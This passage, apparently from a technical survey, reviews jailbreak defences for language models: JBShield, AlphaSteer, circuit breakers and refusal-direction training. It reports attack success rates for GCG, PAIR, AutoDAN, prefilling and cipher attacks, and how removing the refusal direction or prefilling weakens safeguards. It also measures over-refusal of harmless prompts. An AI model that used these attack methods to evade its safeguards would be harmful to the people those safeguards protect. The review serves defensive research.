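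### How much the edits reduce successful attacks

To test the edits, Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts per attack on each model. For GCG, SAA, AutoDAN, PAIR and DrAttack, they generated new prompts against the defended model, which is a stricter test than reusing old ones. For hand-written prompts, Puzzler, Zulu and Base64, they reused existing prompts. (Attackers who design their prompts around the defence are a harder test, which both Zhang and colleagues and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) include.)

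The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the nine attacks. The last two columns come from an ablation study in which Zhang and colleagues left out one of the two edits.

| Model | No defence | Best other defence | JBShield | Subtraction only | Addition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 56% | 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 10% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 2% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
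| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 16% | 0.2% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 7% | 0.2% | 6% | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a fall in attack success from 61% to 2%, though their published figures average about 2.6%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were on Mistral, where GCG worked 36% of the time, hand-written prompts 24% and SAA 12%.

No other defence did well on every model. SafeDecoding, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to favour safe tokens, came close to JBShield on the two Vicuna models but left the average attack success rate at 72% on Mistral and 45% on Llama 3. In-context defence, which puts an example refusal before the user's request, was the best alternative on Llama 3 and Mistral. However, the comparison favours JBShield, because it had 30 examples of each attack to calibrate on, while in-context defence uses about one example for all attacks.

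The zero success rates are also uncertain, because an attack that fails in all 50 trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 6%. Zhang and colleagues had only 50 Puzzler prompts in total and may have tested fewer, since some of the success rates they report for it, such as 95%, are possible with 20 trials but not with 50.

Human judges decided whether the Zulu and Base64 attacks had succeeded. For the other attacks, Zhang and colleagues used a judge model from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. The model agreed well with their own labels on most attacks, but on hand-written prompts its F1 ranged from 0.52 on Vicuna 7B to 1.00 on Llama 3, so the 24% figure for Mistral is less reliable than the 36% for GCG.

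The JBShield paper also tests the harmfulness half of the defence alone, on plain harmful requests. Without a defence, Mistral gave unsafe answers to 30% of the AdvBench requests and 10% of the HEx-PHI ones. With the harmfulness test and the addition, both figures fell to zero. The other four models gave unsafe answers to at most 7% of requests without a defence, and this also fell to zero.

JBShield reduced accuracy and speed only slightly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by less than 2%. The average processing time for a jailbreak on Mistral rose from 0.0810 to 0.0817 seconds, and the defence adds no tokens to the prompt. JBShield edits hidden states only when it flags a prompt, though, and exam questions look nothing like jailbreaks. The MMLU result therefore shows that the detector rarely interferes with exam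 questions, but it doesn't measure how well the model answers harmless prompts that the detector flags by mistake.

### Whether both edits are necessary

On average, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the addition and 13% without the subtraction, so either edit alone achieves most of the reduction from 61%. Using both usually lowers the rate further.

The averages hide large differences between models. On Vicuna 13B, subtraction alone did nearly as well as both edits together, while addition alone let SAA succeed 58% of the time and Puzzler 45%. On Mistral, addition alone worked better than subtraction alone. Puzzler never succeeded on Mistral against both edits together, but always succeeded against either one alone. This looks like a threshold effect, where neither edit moves the hidden state far enough to cause a refusal but their sum does.

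GCG sometimes succeeded more often against both edits together than against one alone. On Mistral, it succeeded 36% of the time against both and 20% against either one alone. On Vicuna 7B, it succeeded 18% of the time against both, 4% against subtraction alone and never against addition alone. Each test used 50 prompts, so the Mistral difference could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the Vicuna difference. The two edits may partly cancel, because the jailbreak direction can overlap with the harmfulness direction, and subtracting the jailbreak direction would then remove some of the harmfulness direction too.

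The ablation doesn't include random vectors of the same length, which stopped some jailbreaks in Ball and colleagues' tests. The reductions here are mostly much larger than those from the random vectors, which suggests that the directions themselves cause most of the reduction.

### False alarms on harmless role-play

Requiring both concepts to be active is meant to protect people who use elaborate framings for harmless purposes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 AutoDAN jailbreaks with a harmless one. The harmfulness test should have flagged none of them.

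| Model | Harmless prompts that registered as toxic, out of 850 |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 692 (81%) |
| Vicuna 13B | 686 (81%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 79 (9%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 (7%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 23 (3%) |

The test gives the wrong result four times out of five on Mistral and Vicuna 13B, which is a failure rather than the "slight decline" Zhang and colleagues describe. In these two models, the harmfulness direction apparently responds to the wrapper as well as to the request inside it, possibly because the harmless calibration prompts are all short, plain Alpaca instructions. The direction from these to harmful requests may partly reflect how much a prompt differs from an Alpaca instruction, and a long role-play prompt differs too. Adding harmless role-play prompts to the calibration set could reduce the problem.

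The results do not include separate figures for the jailbreak test, and its column only contains the prompts left over after the harmfulness test. But these prompts still have AutoDAN wrappers, which the jailbreak test is designed to recognise, so JBShield would probably edit most of those that registered as toxic. A novelist using Mistral with an elaborate character prompt might then get needless refusals.

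These results also weaken the theory behind JBShield. If a harmless request in an AutoDAN wrapper usually scores as toxic, a high score for a harmful request in the same wrapper is poor evidence that the model has recognised the harm. The results fit the theory better for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna 7B, where more than 90% of the harmless versions scored below the threshold.

### More calibration data doesn't always help

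Zhang and colleagues chose 30 prompts of each kind after trying between 10 and 50 on Mistral. These are the F1 scores for some of the attacks:

| Prompts of each kind | Hand-written | GCG | PAIR | DrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

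With 10 calibration prompts, the detector missed nearly all the PAIR jailbreaks, and 30 prompts gave the best result. For hand-written prompts and DrAttack, the scores mostly fell as the calibration set grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but more data normally reduces overfitting. The method may instead be too simple for these attacks. Hand-written jailbreaks vary widely, and a single direction and threshold may fit a small, fairly uniform sample better than a large, varied one.

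Some of the variation may also be chance. Zhang and colleagues warn in the guide to their code that results can change with the random choice of calibration prompts, although the conference's evaluators awarded the code a badge for reproduced results. Repeating each row of the table with many different samples would show how much of the decline is real. The choice of 30 also relied on the same scores that appear in the main results for Mistral, so those results may look slightly too good.

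### A separate calibration for each attack

The harmfulness direction comes from harmful and harmless prompts, so it is the same for every attack. The jailbreak layer, direction, threshold and strength all depend on the 30 jailbreak examples. In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues fitted these four separately for each of the nine attacks, then tested each version on more prompts from the same attack. The GCG detector, for example, was fitted on GCG examples and mostly had to detect other GCG prompts.

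An operator doesn't know which attack the next prompt will use, or whether it is an attack at all. The operator could run all nine jailbreak tests on every prompt, but then any of them could raise a false alarm. If each version of the detector had an independent 2% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, together they would flag about 17% of harmless prompts. The true figure would probably be lower, because all nine versions share the same harmfulness test and would tend to make the same mistakes.

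The operator would also need a rule for choosing the edit when several jailbreak tests are positive at once. Subtracting every matching direction could disturb the hidden states far more than the edits that Zhang and colleagues tested. Subtracting only the best match would disturb them less, but that match might be the wrong direction for a prompt that combines two attacks. Fitting a single direction to a mixture of attacks would avoid the choice, but that direction would have to represent both a GCG suffix and a translation into Zulu. Judging by their word lists, these two attacks seem to have little in common.

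## How can an edit stop harmful prompts without spoiling ordinary ones?

An edit that adds the refusal direction to every prompt's hidden states can stop almost any jailbreak, but it also makes the model refuse many harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *AlphaSteer*, using three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried seven kinds of jailbreak, each on 100 harmful questions, and then tested the models on ordinary tasks. Each cell in the table gives the result without the edit, then with it.

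| Model | Successful attacks | XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 50% → 10% | 81% → 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% → 0% | 97% → 72% | 50% → 5% | 96% → 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% → 1% | 82% → 6% | 50% → 4% | 79% → 0% |

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares the edited and unedited models' answers to everyday requests. The unedited model is the baseline, so it scores 50% by definition. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and Sheng and colleagues used 100 of them.

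Over-refusal and loss of ability are separate side effects, so a defence can look harmless on a test of one and badly fail a test of the other. With the edit, Llama refused nearly all the XSTest prompts but still solved most of the maths problems, while Qwen answered most of the XSTest prompts but could no longer do maths.

A weaker vector would do less damage but stop fewer attacks. Most alternatives make the size of the edit depend on the prompt, so that harmless prompts get little or none of it.

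### Editing only when a condition is met

Conditional activation steering (CAST), a method from 2024, checks each prompt before editing the model's hidden states. It computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's hidden state and a "condition vector", and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold.

How much the edit affects ordinary users then depends on how often harmless prompts meet the condition. Suppose the refusal vector, applied to every prompt, lowers the share of harmless prompts that a model answers from 92% to 4%, a loss of 88 percentage points. If 3% of harmless prompts meet the condition, the average loss is about 2.6 points. But the average can be this low even if some users' harmless prompts almost always meet the condition.

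Sheng and colleagues found such a group, maths problems, when they ran CAST themselves. On Llama, CAST cut successful attacks from 51% to 17%, and the model still answered 90% of the XSTest prompts. However, none of the three models solved any of the maths problems. In Llama, the condition values for these problems mostly fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Similarly, JBShield's detector often mistakes harmless role-play for harmful requests in some models.

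The maths result comes from the developers of a rival method, so it may make CAST look worse than it is. An operator could include maths problems when choosing the threshold. The condition also can't be the only cause of the zero score on Llama, because the model still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems when Sheng and colleagues added their own refusal vector to every prompt. CAST's vector must have been more disruptive, or they applied it more strongly.

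### Editing only a few coordinates

Another approach is to edit every prompt but change fewer of the numbers in its hidden states. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, find a safety direction d by applying PCA to the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. They keep the 5% of its coordinates with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. If m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate they keep and a 0 for each of the others, the edit is

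h' = h + a(d ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate. They apply it to the last token of every prompt at selected layers, with the same strength a for all prompts.

Their tests cover nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten attacks. In Llama 3 8B, successful attacks fell from 31% to 1%, and in the 70-billion-parameter version from 39% to zero. The method was less effective on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate fell from 37% to 22%. AlpacaEval win rates stayed between 47% and 54%. (The results for two of the smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 7B, are almost identical, probably because of a copying error.)

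Shen and colleagues conclude that safety information is sparse, meaning that only a few coordinates hold most of it, but their results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Even if the coordinates of d followed a bell curve, the 5% largest in magnitude would account for about 28% of its squared length. A vector that kept only those coordinates would have a cosine similarity of about 0.53 with the full one, compared with 0.22 for a random 5%. A few large coordinates should therefore work fairly well, and better than random ones, even without any special sparsity.

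The mask also shortens the vector, so editing all the coordinates at the same strength a is a much larger edit, and it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate sharply. When Shen and colleagues varied a in Llama 3.1 8B, editing 5% of the coordinates gave nearly the same balance between safety and usefulness as editing all of them. Most of the protection for ordinary prompts may therefore come from choosing a moderate strength.

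AlpacaEval contains everyday requests, few of which a model is likely to refuse. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, Jailbreak Antidote lowered the share of XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 92% to 85%, and the share that Gemma 2 9B answered from 82% to 71%. With the method applied, attacks succeeded 23% of the time on Llama and 70% on Gemma, whereas Shen and colleagues measured 22% on both. The two teams used different sets of attacks and may have applied the edit at different strengths, so it is hard to know how well the method works on Gemma.

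### Limiting unusual values

Gao and colleagues try to keep hidden states inside their proposed "safety boundary" by limiting how far each coordinate x can move from a typical value μ:

x' = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so x' stays within α of μ. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a coordinate of 0.2 hardly changes, 1 becomes 0.92 and 6 becomes 1.99.

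This leaves typical values alone only if α times β is close to 1, because that product is the slope of the function at μ. A larger product exaggerates small deviations and a smaller one shrinks them. Gao and colleagues use an automated search to choose α, β and the layers to edit. The search maximises

0.8 × (share of attacks refused) + 0.2 × (share of layers left unedited)

Neither term measures how well the model answers harmless prompts, so the search protects those answers only indirectly, by favouring edits to fewer layers. Gao and colleagues also compute μ from 400 harmful prompts, so the edit pulls unusual values towards those typical of harmful prompts.

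The search mostly chose low and middle layers, such as layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B. The average success rate of four attacks fell from about 27% to 2% in Llama 2 7B and from about 88% to 31% in Vicuna 7B. The abstract's claim that the defence stops over 98% of attacks fits Llama 2 but not Vicuna. Gao and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's weaker safety training gives it a less distinct boundary. GCG never succeeded against the edited Vicuna, but AutoDAN succeeded 56% of the time. This fits the idea that limiting unusual values works best against unusual text, although the search used GCG attacks to tune the defence.

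On a test of 1,000 varied instructions, Vicuna's answers had an average quality score of 3.33 out of 5 with the defence and 3.28 without it. This is good evidence that the edit preserves general ability, but the test wasn't designed to provoke over-refusal.

### Steering back to a learned safe region

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns the shape of the safe region from examples. It trains a small neural network b that scores each hidden state, with b(h) ≥ 0 meaning safe. The edit corrects only hidden states that fail this test. Because b can be non-linear, the boundary of the safe region can curve.

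The method, BarrierSteer, checks the hidden states while the model writes its answer, so it could catch a disguised request whose harm becomes clear only in the response, as Chua and colleagues' results suggest can happen with code. But the training labels are crude, because Tran and colleagues label every token in an unsafe answer as unsafe, including opening words that could just as well begin a harmless one.

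Tran and colleagues borrow the correction from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep machines such as robots within safe limits. They treat the change from one token's hidden state to the next as a movement. If the new state h_t is unsafe, they look for the movement u that is closest to the original one and satisfies

∇b(h_t)·u + αb(h_t) ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the gradient of the safety score, and a larger α forces a stronger correction. The corrected state is the previous token's state plus u.

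Suppose a hidden state is a single number and b(h) = 4 − h², so values between −2 and 2 are safe. The previous token's value was 1 and the new one is 3, a movement of +2. At 3, the score b is −5 and its slope is −6. With α = 1, the movement u must satisfy −6u − 5 ≥ 0, so it can be at most about −0.83. The edit replaces +2 with −0.83, the nearest permitted movement, which gives a corrected value of 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. That is well inside the safe region, although moving from 3 to 2 would have been enough. With thousands of dimensions, the correction changes the hidden state only along the gradient, but it can still be larger than necessary.

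Several constraints, such as avoiding violence and protecting privacy, can share one score:

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

B is a smooth version of the lowest individual score, and it is always at least slightly stricter. For example, if three constraints each score a safe 0.5 and κ is 1, B is about −0.6, and the edit treats the state as unsafe. With K constraints, B is at most ln(K)/κ below the lowest score, so an operator who adds constraints may need to increase κ to avoid extra false alarms.

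Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four model families and ten attacks. They report that it greatly reduced attack success, preserved MMLU and GSM8K scores, and caused less over-refusal than fixed-direction steering. The control-theory guarantees apply only if b correctly separates safe hidden states from unsafe ones, which is the difficult part of the problem.

### A matrix that ignores ordinary prompts

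AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the hidden state:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

Sheng and colleagues start with a set of harmless prompts, whose hidden states form the columns of a matrix H. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the harmless hidden states along that direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, none of these hidden states has any component along that direction. The directions with zero eigenvalues span what the researchers call the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of a hidden state that lies in the null space and deletes the rest, so Ph is zero for the hidden state h of every harmless prompt in the set.

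Next, they set Δ = MP and choose the matrix M that minimises

‖MPH_m − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

The columns of H_m are the hidden states of harmful prompts, and every column of R is the same vector r. The first term makes the edit reproduce r for harmful prompts, and the second keeps the matrix small. An exact formula gives the best M, so the operator can compute it without gradient descent.

Because every column of R is identical, the formula simplifies in a way that Sheng and colleagues don't mention. The matrix Δ is always the product of r and a single row of numbers w, so the edit is

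h' = h + λ(w·h)r

AlphaSteer is therefore a linear detector attached to an ordinary refusal vector. The detector's score, w·h, should be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The edit is the refusal vector multiplied by this score, with no threshold, so a prompt that scores 0.5 gets half of the full edit, and a prompt with a negative score is pushed away from refusal.

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, which measure how much a prompt is about cooking, how much it is about computing and how harmful it is. The harmless prompts in the calibration set have hidden states (4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 0). These span the plane of the first two axes, so the null space is the third axis, and P sets the first two numbers to zero.

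The harmful prompts are (1, 2, 4) and (3, 2, 4), and P maps both to (0, 0, 4). With a negligible penalty, the fit gives w = (0, 0, 0.25), so both score 1. Let r be (1, −1, 2) and λ be 1.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Score | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from the calibration set | (1, 2, 4) | 1 | (2, 1, 6) |
| New and harmless, about computing | (2, 5, 0) | 0 | (2, 5, 0) |
| New and harmful, with a weaker signal | (3, 1, 2) | 0.5 | (3.5, 0.5, 3) |
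| New and harmless, with a slight harm signal | (4, 1, 1) | 0.25 | (4.25, 0.75, 1.5) |

The size of the edit depends only on the third number, but the edit can change all three. It doesn't change the new computing prompt, even though that prompt wasn't in the calibration set, because the prompt lies in the plane that the harmless prompts span. The last prompt lies outside that plane, so the edit pushes it slightly towards refusal.

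In real models, hardly any direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero when the harmless set is large. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero, which leaves about 1,640 of Llama's 4,096 directions protected. They also tried other percentages on Llama.

| Share of directions open to the edit | Successful attacks | XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
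| 10% | 18% | 93% | 81% |
| 30% | 8% | 92% | 80% |
| 60% | 7% | 91% | 84% |
| 90% | 2% | 88% | 78% |
| 99% | 1% | 78% | 33% |

A detector with more directions can recognise more harmful prompts, but it also responds to more harmless ones. Still, across a wide range of settings, protection improves with little effect on harmless prompts.

### How AlphaSteer compares with the alternatives

For their main tests, Sheng and colleagues computed the null space from about 14,000 harmless prompts and fitted the matrix to 2,000 harmful ones, none of which used the attack types in the test. They computed r by comparing harmful prompts the model refused with harmful ones it answered. This avoids the usual confusion between harmfulness and refusal, because every prompt in the comparison is harmful.

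The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The Surgical method tries to remove the part of the refusal vector that causes false refusals, then adds the rest to every prompt.

| Method | Successful attacks | XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 51% | 92% | 50% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 4% | 10% | 65% |
| Surgical | 17% | 62% | 47% | 80% |
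| CAST | 17% | 90% | 31% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23% | 85% | 47% | 81% |
| AlphaSteer | 7% | 91% | 48% | 84% |

(The attack rates are averages of the results for each attack, because several of the published averages don't match them.)

AlphaSteer also lowered attack success to 3% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 2% in Gemma 2 9B. With it, each of the three models refused only three to seven more of the 250 XSTest prompts. It did worst on Llama, where requests written in cipher still succeeded 37% of the time. Each maths score is based on 100 questions, so the gain from 81% to 84% is probably due to chance.

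Sheng and colleagues chose the settings for all the methods, and developers usually know best how to tune their own methods. The harmless set also included 900 problems from the training half of a maths benchmark, which could have given AlphaSteer an advantage on the maths tests. Leaving them out lowered Qwen's GSM8K score from 95% to 91% and made almost no difference to the other two models' scores, so the advantage seems small.

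When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear fit with a more complex detector, a small neural network, attack success stayed at about 7%, but the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell to 64%. They suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

### Too few harmless prompts

The null space contains every direction that the collected harmless prompts don't use, including directions that a larger set would have used. Suppose the operator in the three-number example had collected only the cooking prompt (4, 0, 0). The null space would then include the computing axis as well as the harm axis. Both harmful prompts involve some computing, so P would turn them into (0, 2, 4), and the smallest w that scores them at 1 would be (0, 0.1, 0.2). The harmless computing prompt (2, 5, 0) would then score 0.5 and get half of the refusal vector.

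Sheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama when they reduced the harmless set from 14,000 prompts to 3,000. The share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 91% to 58%, and the average of four scores for ordinary use fell from 67 to 53. With only 1,000 harmless prompts, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, but scores for ordinary use fell further as the edit came to act more like a refusal vector applied to every prompt.

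To check whether a set is large enough, they measure how much of a new harmless prompt's hidden state lies in the protected directions:

coverage = ‖protected part of h‖² / ‖h‖²

With 14,000 prompts, coverage in Llama was between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the layer. These figures look safer than they are because they use squared lengths. At a coverage of 0.96, the unprotected part has 4% of the squared length but 20% of the length. Whether this matters depends on how much of the unprotected part lies along w, which coverage doesn't measure.

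Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, adapted the method to models that take images as well as text. They agree that too few harmless examples leave the null space poorly constrained, but they found only a minor loss of ability, and adding examples stopped helping at around eight harmless hidden states. Eight hidden states can span at most eight of the 5,120 dimensions in a model like LLaVA 13B, so nearly all directions would have been open to the edit.

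Zhu and colleagues' results may differ from Sheng and colleagues' because of the kind of attack they tested, which used images with small, deliberately computed distortions. If these distortions leave a distinctive trace in the hidden states, the detector can respond to that trace and not to ordinary images and text, even if the null space is much too large. A harmful question in plain English is far more similar to a harmless one, so the operator needs many harmless examples to tell them apart.

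The NullSteer defence cut attack success in MiniGPT-4 from 54% to 7% on the strongest distortions. XSTest scores rose by less than one percentage point in all three models. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of understanding images and text together, rose from 19.4 to 21.1 in MiniGPT-4 and fell from 32.6 to 31.2 in LLaVA.

NullSteer's formula has an extra term meant to suppress features of the jailbreak. As printed, the term instead rewards edits that resemble those features, which would add them to the hidden state. The published results look too good for an edit that does this, so the formula probably has a sign error.

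### Running cost and access

All these edits add little computing time, because they add no tokens and don't call a second language model. Gao and colleagues' defence raised the average time per query on Vicuna 7B from 2.291 to 2.302 seconds. Shen and colleagues found that Jailbreak Antidote had the shortest time per query of the defences they compared. But time per query can be misleading, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring time per token, which rose from 173.2 to 173.6 milliseconds on MiniGPT-4 and by less than 1% on the other two models.

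AlphaSteer's matrix for Llama has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so applying it takes about 17 million multiplications per token at each edited layer. A normal layer of this model has roughly 220 million weights, so this adds about 8% to that layer's computation. Storing w and r instead of the full matrix would avoid nearly all of the extra work. Fitting the matrix took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes to train the model to refuse the same harmful prompts. BarrierSteer evaluates a small network and its gradient, but Tran and colleagues report that its steering step is 58 to 79 times faster than SaP, an earlier method that searches for a safe hidden state by gradient descent.

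Preparing and maintaining the edit may take more work than running it. Hidden states differ between models, so the operator has to repeat the calibration for each new one, and the best strength can vary a lot. Sheng and colleagues set the strength, λ, to 0.5 for Llama and 0.14 for Gemma. The operator also needs harmless prompts that represent what users ask, including specialised subjects such as maths.

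The edits need access to the model's internals, so a company can enforce them only on models it serves itself. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the edit out or reverse it. Shen and colleagues found that reversing the edit, by setting its strength to a negative value, made models less safe than no edit.

Detectors that only read hidden states are easier to add to a product, because a false alarm needn't change the model's computation. Tran and colleagues cite promising results from such detectors in production-grade settings. An operator who already runs one has much of what a conditional edit needs, but would still have to test how the edit affects harmless conversations when a false alarm triggers it.

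## Can training build the protection into the model?

Steering and projection removal change a model's hidden states each time it runs, without changing its weights. An engineer can instead train the model so that its hidden states resist jailbreaks without edits at run time. Several of these training methods use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. This takes much less memory than retraining every weight.

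### Rerouting harmful hidden states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that the hidden states that would lead to a harmful answer no longer produce one. They use a circuit breaker set of harmful answers and a retain set of ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, which already refuses most harmful requests, the retain set also includes refusals.

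Let h₀ be a hidden state in the original model and h the hidden state for the same text in the model being trained. The rerouting loss applies to the harmful text:

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h₀))

The retain loss applies to everything else:

L_r = ‖h − h₀‖

The rerouting loss pushes h until it is perpendicular to h₀. If h₀ is (3, 4), a new state of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and a high loss, while (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and no loss. The retain loss keeps hidden states for other text where they were. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start and half at the end.

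The circuit breaker set has to produce the hidden states a model has when it writes something harmful, which is difficult if the model refuses. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the harmful request from training examples and keep only the answer. After training, a model that begins a harmful answer tends to produce incoherent text instead of a refusal.

They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, with no attack and with nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, fell from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral and from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama. PAIR remained the most successful attack on Mistral, at 23.3%.

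The side effects were small. On 500 real user requests, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most half a point.

Zou and colleagues claim that circuit breakers work against unseen attacks because the hidden states behind a harmful answer don't depend on which prompt produced it. However, they used attacks from HarmBench's validation set to choose the training settings, so they didn't develop the method entirely without attack data. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted requests in that category well, but training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, transferred less well to the others. Later evaluations, by developers of rival methods, suggest that the original results overstated the robustness of circuit breakers.

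### Refusing without the refusal direction

Removing the refusal direction from their hidden states makes many chat models comply with harmful requests. Training a model to refuse while the direction is missing can prepare it for this. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this training, called ReFAT. Adversarial training normally searches for a successful attack at every step, which is slow. ReFAT replaces that search by removing the hidden states' projection onto the refusal direction.

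Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut with an experiment on three models. They took successful jailbreaks and reset each hidden state's component along the refusal direction to its average for harmful requests without a jailbreak. Almost all the attacks then failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by removing refusal. But this edit would probably have stopped the attacks however they worked, because strengthening the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

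The training loss has three parts, each averaged over the examples:

loss = −p·log P(refusal, given a harmful prompt with the direction removed)
− (1 − p)·log P(refusal, given a harmful prompt)
− log P(helpful answer, given a harmless prompt)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the target answer, and p is how often training removes the direction. The direction shifts as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recompute it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. After training, the model runs without having the direction removed.

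The table shows each result before and after training. The first column of results averages GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written prompts.

| Model | Prompt attacks | Refusal direction removed | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% → 8% | 53% → 10% | 97% → 98% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 71% → 18% | 86% → 21% | 92% → 88% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 35% → 9% | 93% → 19% | 89% → 89% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

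Training on the same refusals without removing the direction left the average success rate of prompt attacks at 17% on Llama, 42% on Mistral and 26% on Gemma. The removal therefore accounts for much of the improvement. A training step with the removal takes about 1.5 forward passes through the model, compared with 2,566 for R2D2, a method that searches for GCG attacks as it trains.

Some GCG prompts still worked on the trained Llama model by pushing it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the harmless prompts they used to compute the direction were too uniform, and suggest using more varied ones. Coalson and Hong (2026) report in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that ReFAT has no official code and that they could not reliably reproduce its reported results.

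DeepRefusal, a method from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the direction at random places. For each layer, the training program draws a number Q that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For each token at that layer, it draws another such number M. The edit is

h' = h − Q·M·(h·v)v

With p = 0.5, the program removes the direction about a quarter of the time, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Xie and colleagues also train the model to refuse after they have filled in the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which prepares it for prefilling attacks.

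| Model | Hand-written prompts | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% → 0% | 87.1% → 0.2% | 24% → 2% | 86.8% → 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.6% → 0% | 49.0% → 0% | 34% → 6% | 30.1% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8% → 1.5% | 86.5% → 73.5% | 82% → 8% | 95.8% → 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 10.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 0% | 46% → 0% | 17.5% → 0% |

Xie and colleagues claim that DeepRefusal cuts attack success by about 95%, but CodeAttack still worked almost three-quarters of the time on Mistral.

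Both parts of the training matter. In Llama 3, training on the harmful openings without removing the direction stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, but GCG still succeeded 50% of the time. Removing the direction without training on the openings gave the same GCG success rate, and prefilling worked 84% of the time. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Attacks that removed the refusal direction from the finished model then succeeded 76% of the time instead of 0.2%. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often didn't control refusal.

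More removal also increased over-refusal. On 200 harmless prompts that look dangerous, the Llama 3 model refused 20% when p was 0, 28.5% when p was 0.5 and 49.5% when p was 1. Xie and colleagues say that DeepRefusal doesn't significantly increase over-refusal, but they don't give figures for the original models. In Coalson and Hong's tests, Llama 3 answered 98% of XSTest prompts without DeepRefusal and 70% with it.

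MMLU scores changed by less than one point on all four models. Scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations out of 10, fell by 0.4 to 0.95. Ordinary refusal training caused similar drops on most of the models, so removing the direction probably isn't the main cause.

### Building several refusal mechanisms

ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove only one direction at a time, so a model could still depend on a few directions that an attack might suppress together. Coalson and Hong try to prevent this by training the model to refuse without any of the directions they have found so far. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from engineering, where it describes a safety system that blocks access when part of it breaks. Their procedure is a loop:

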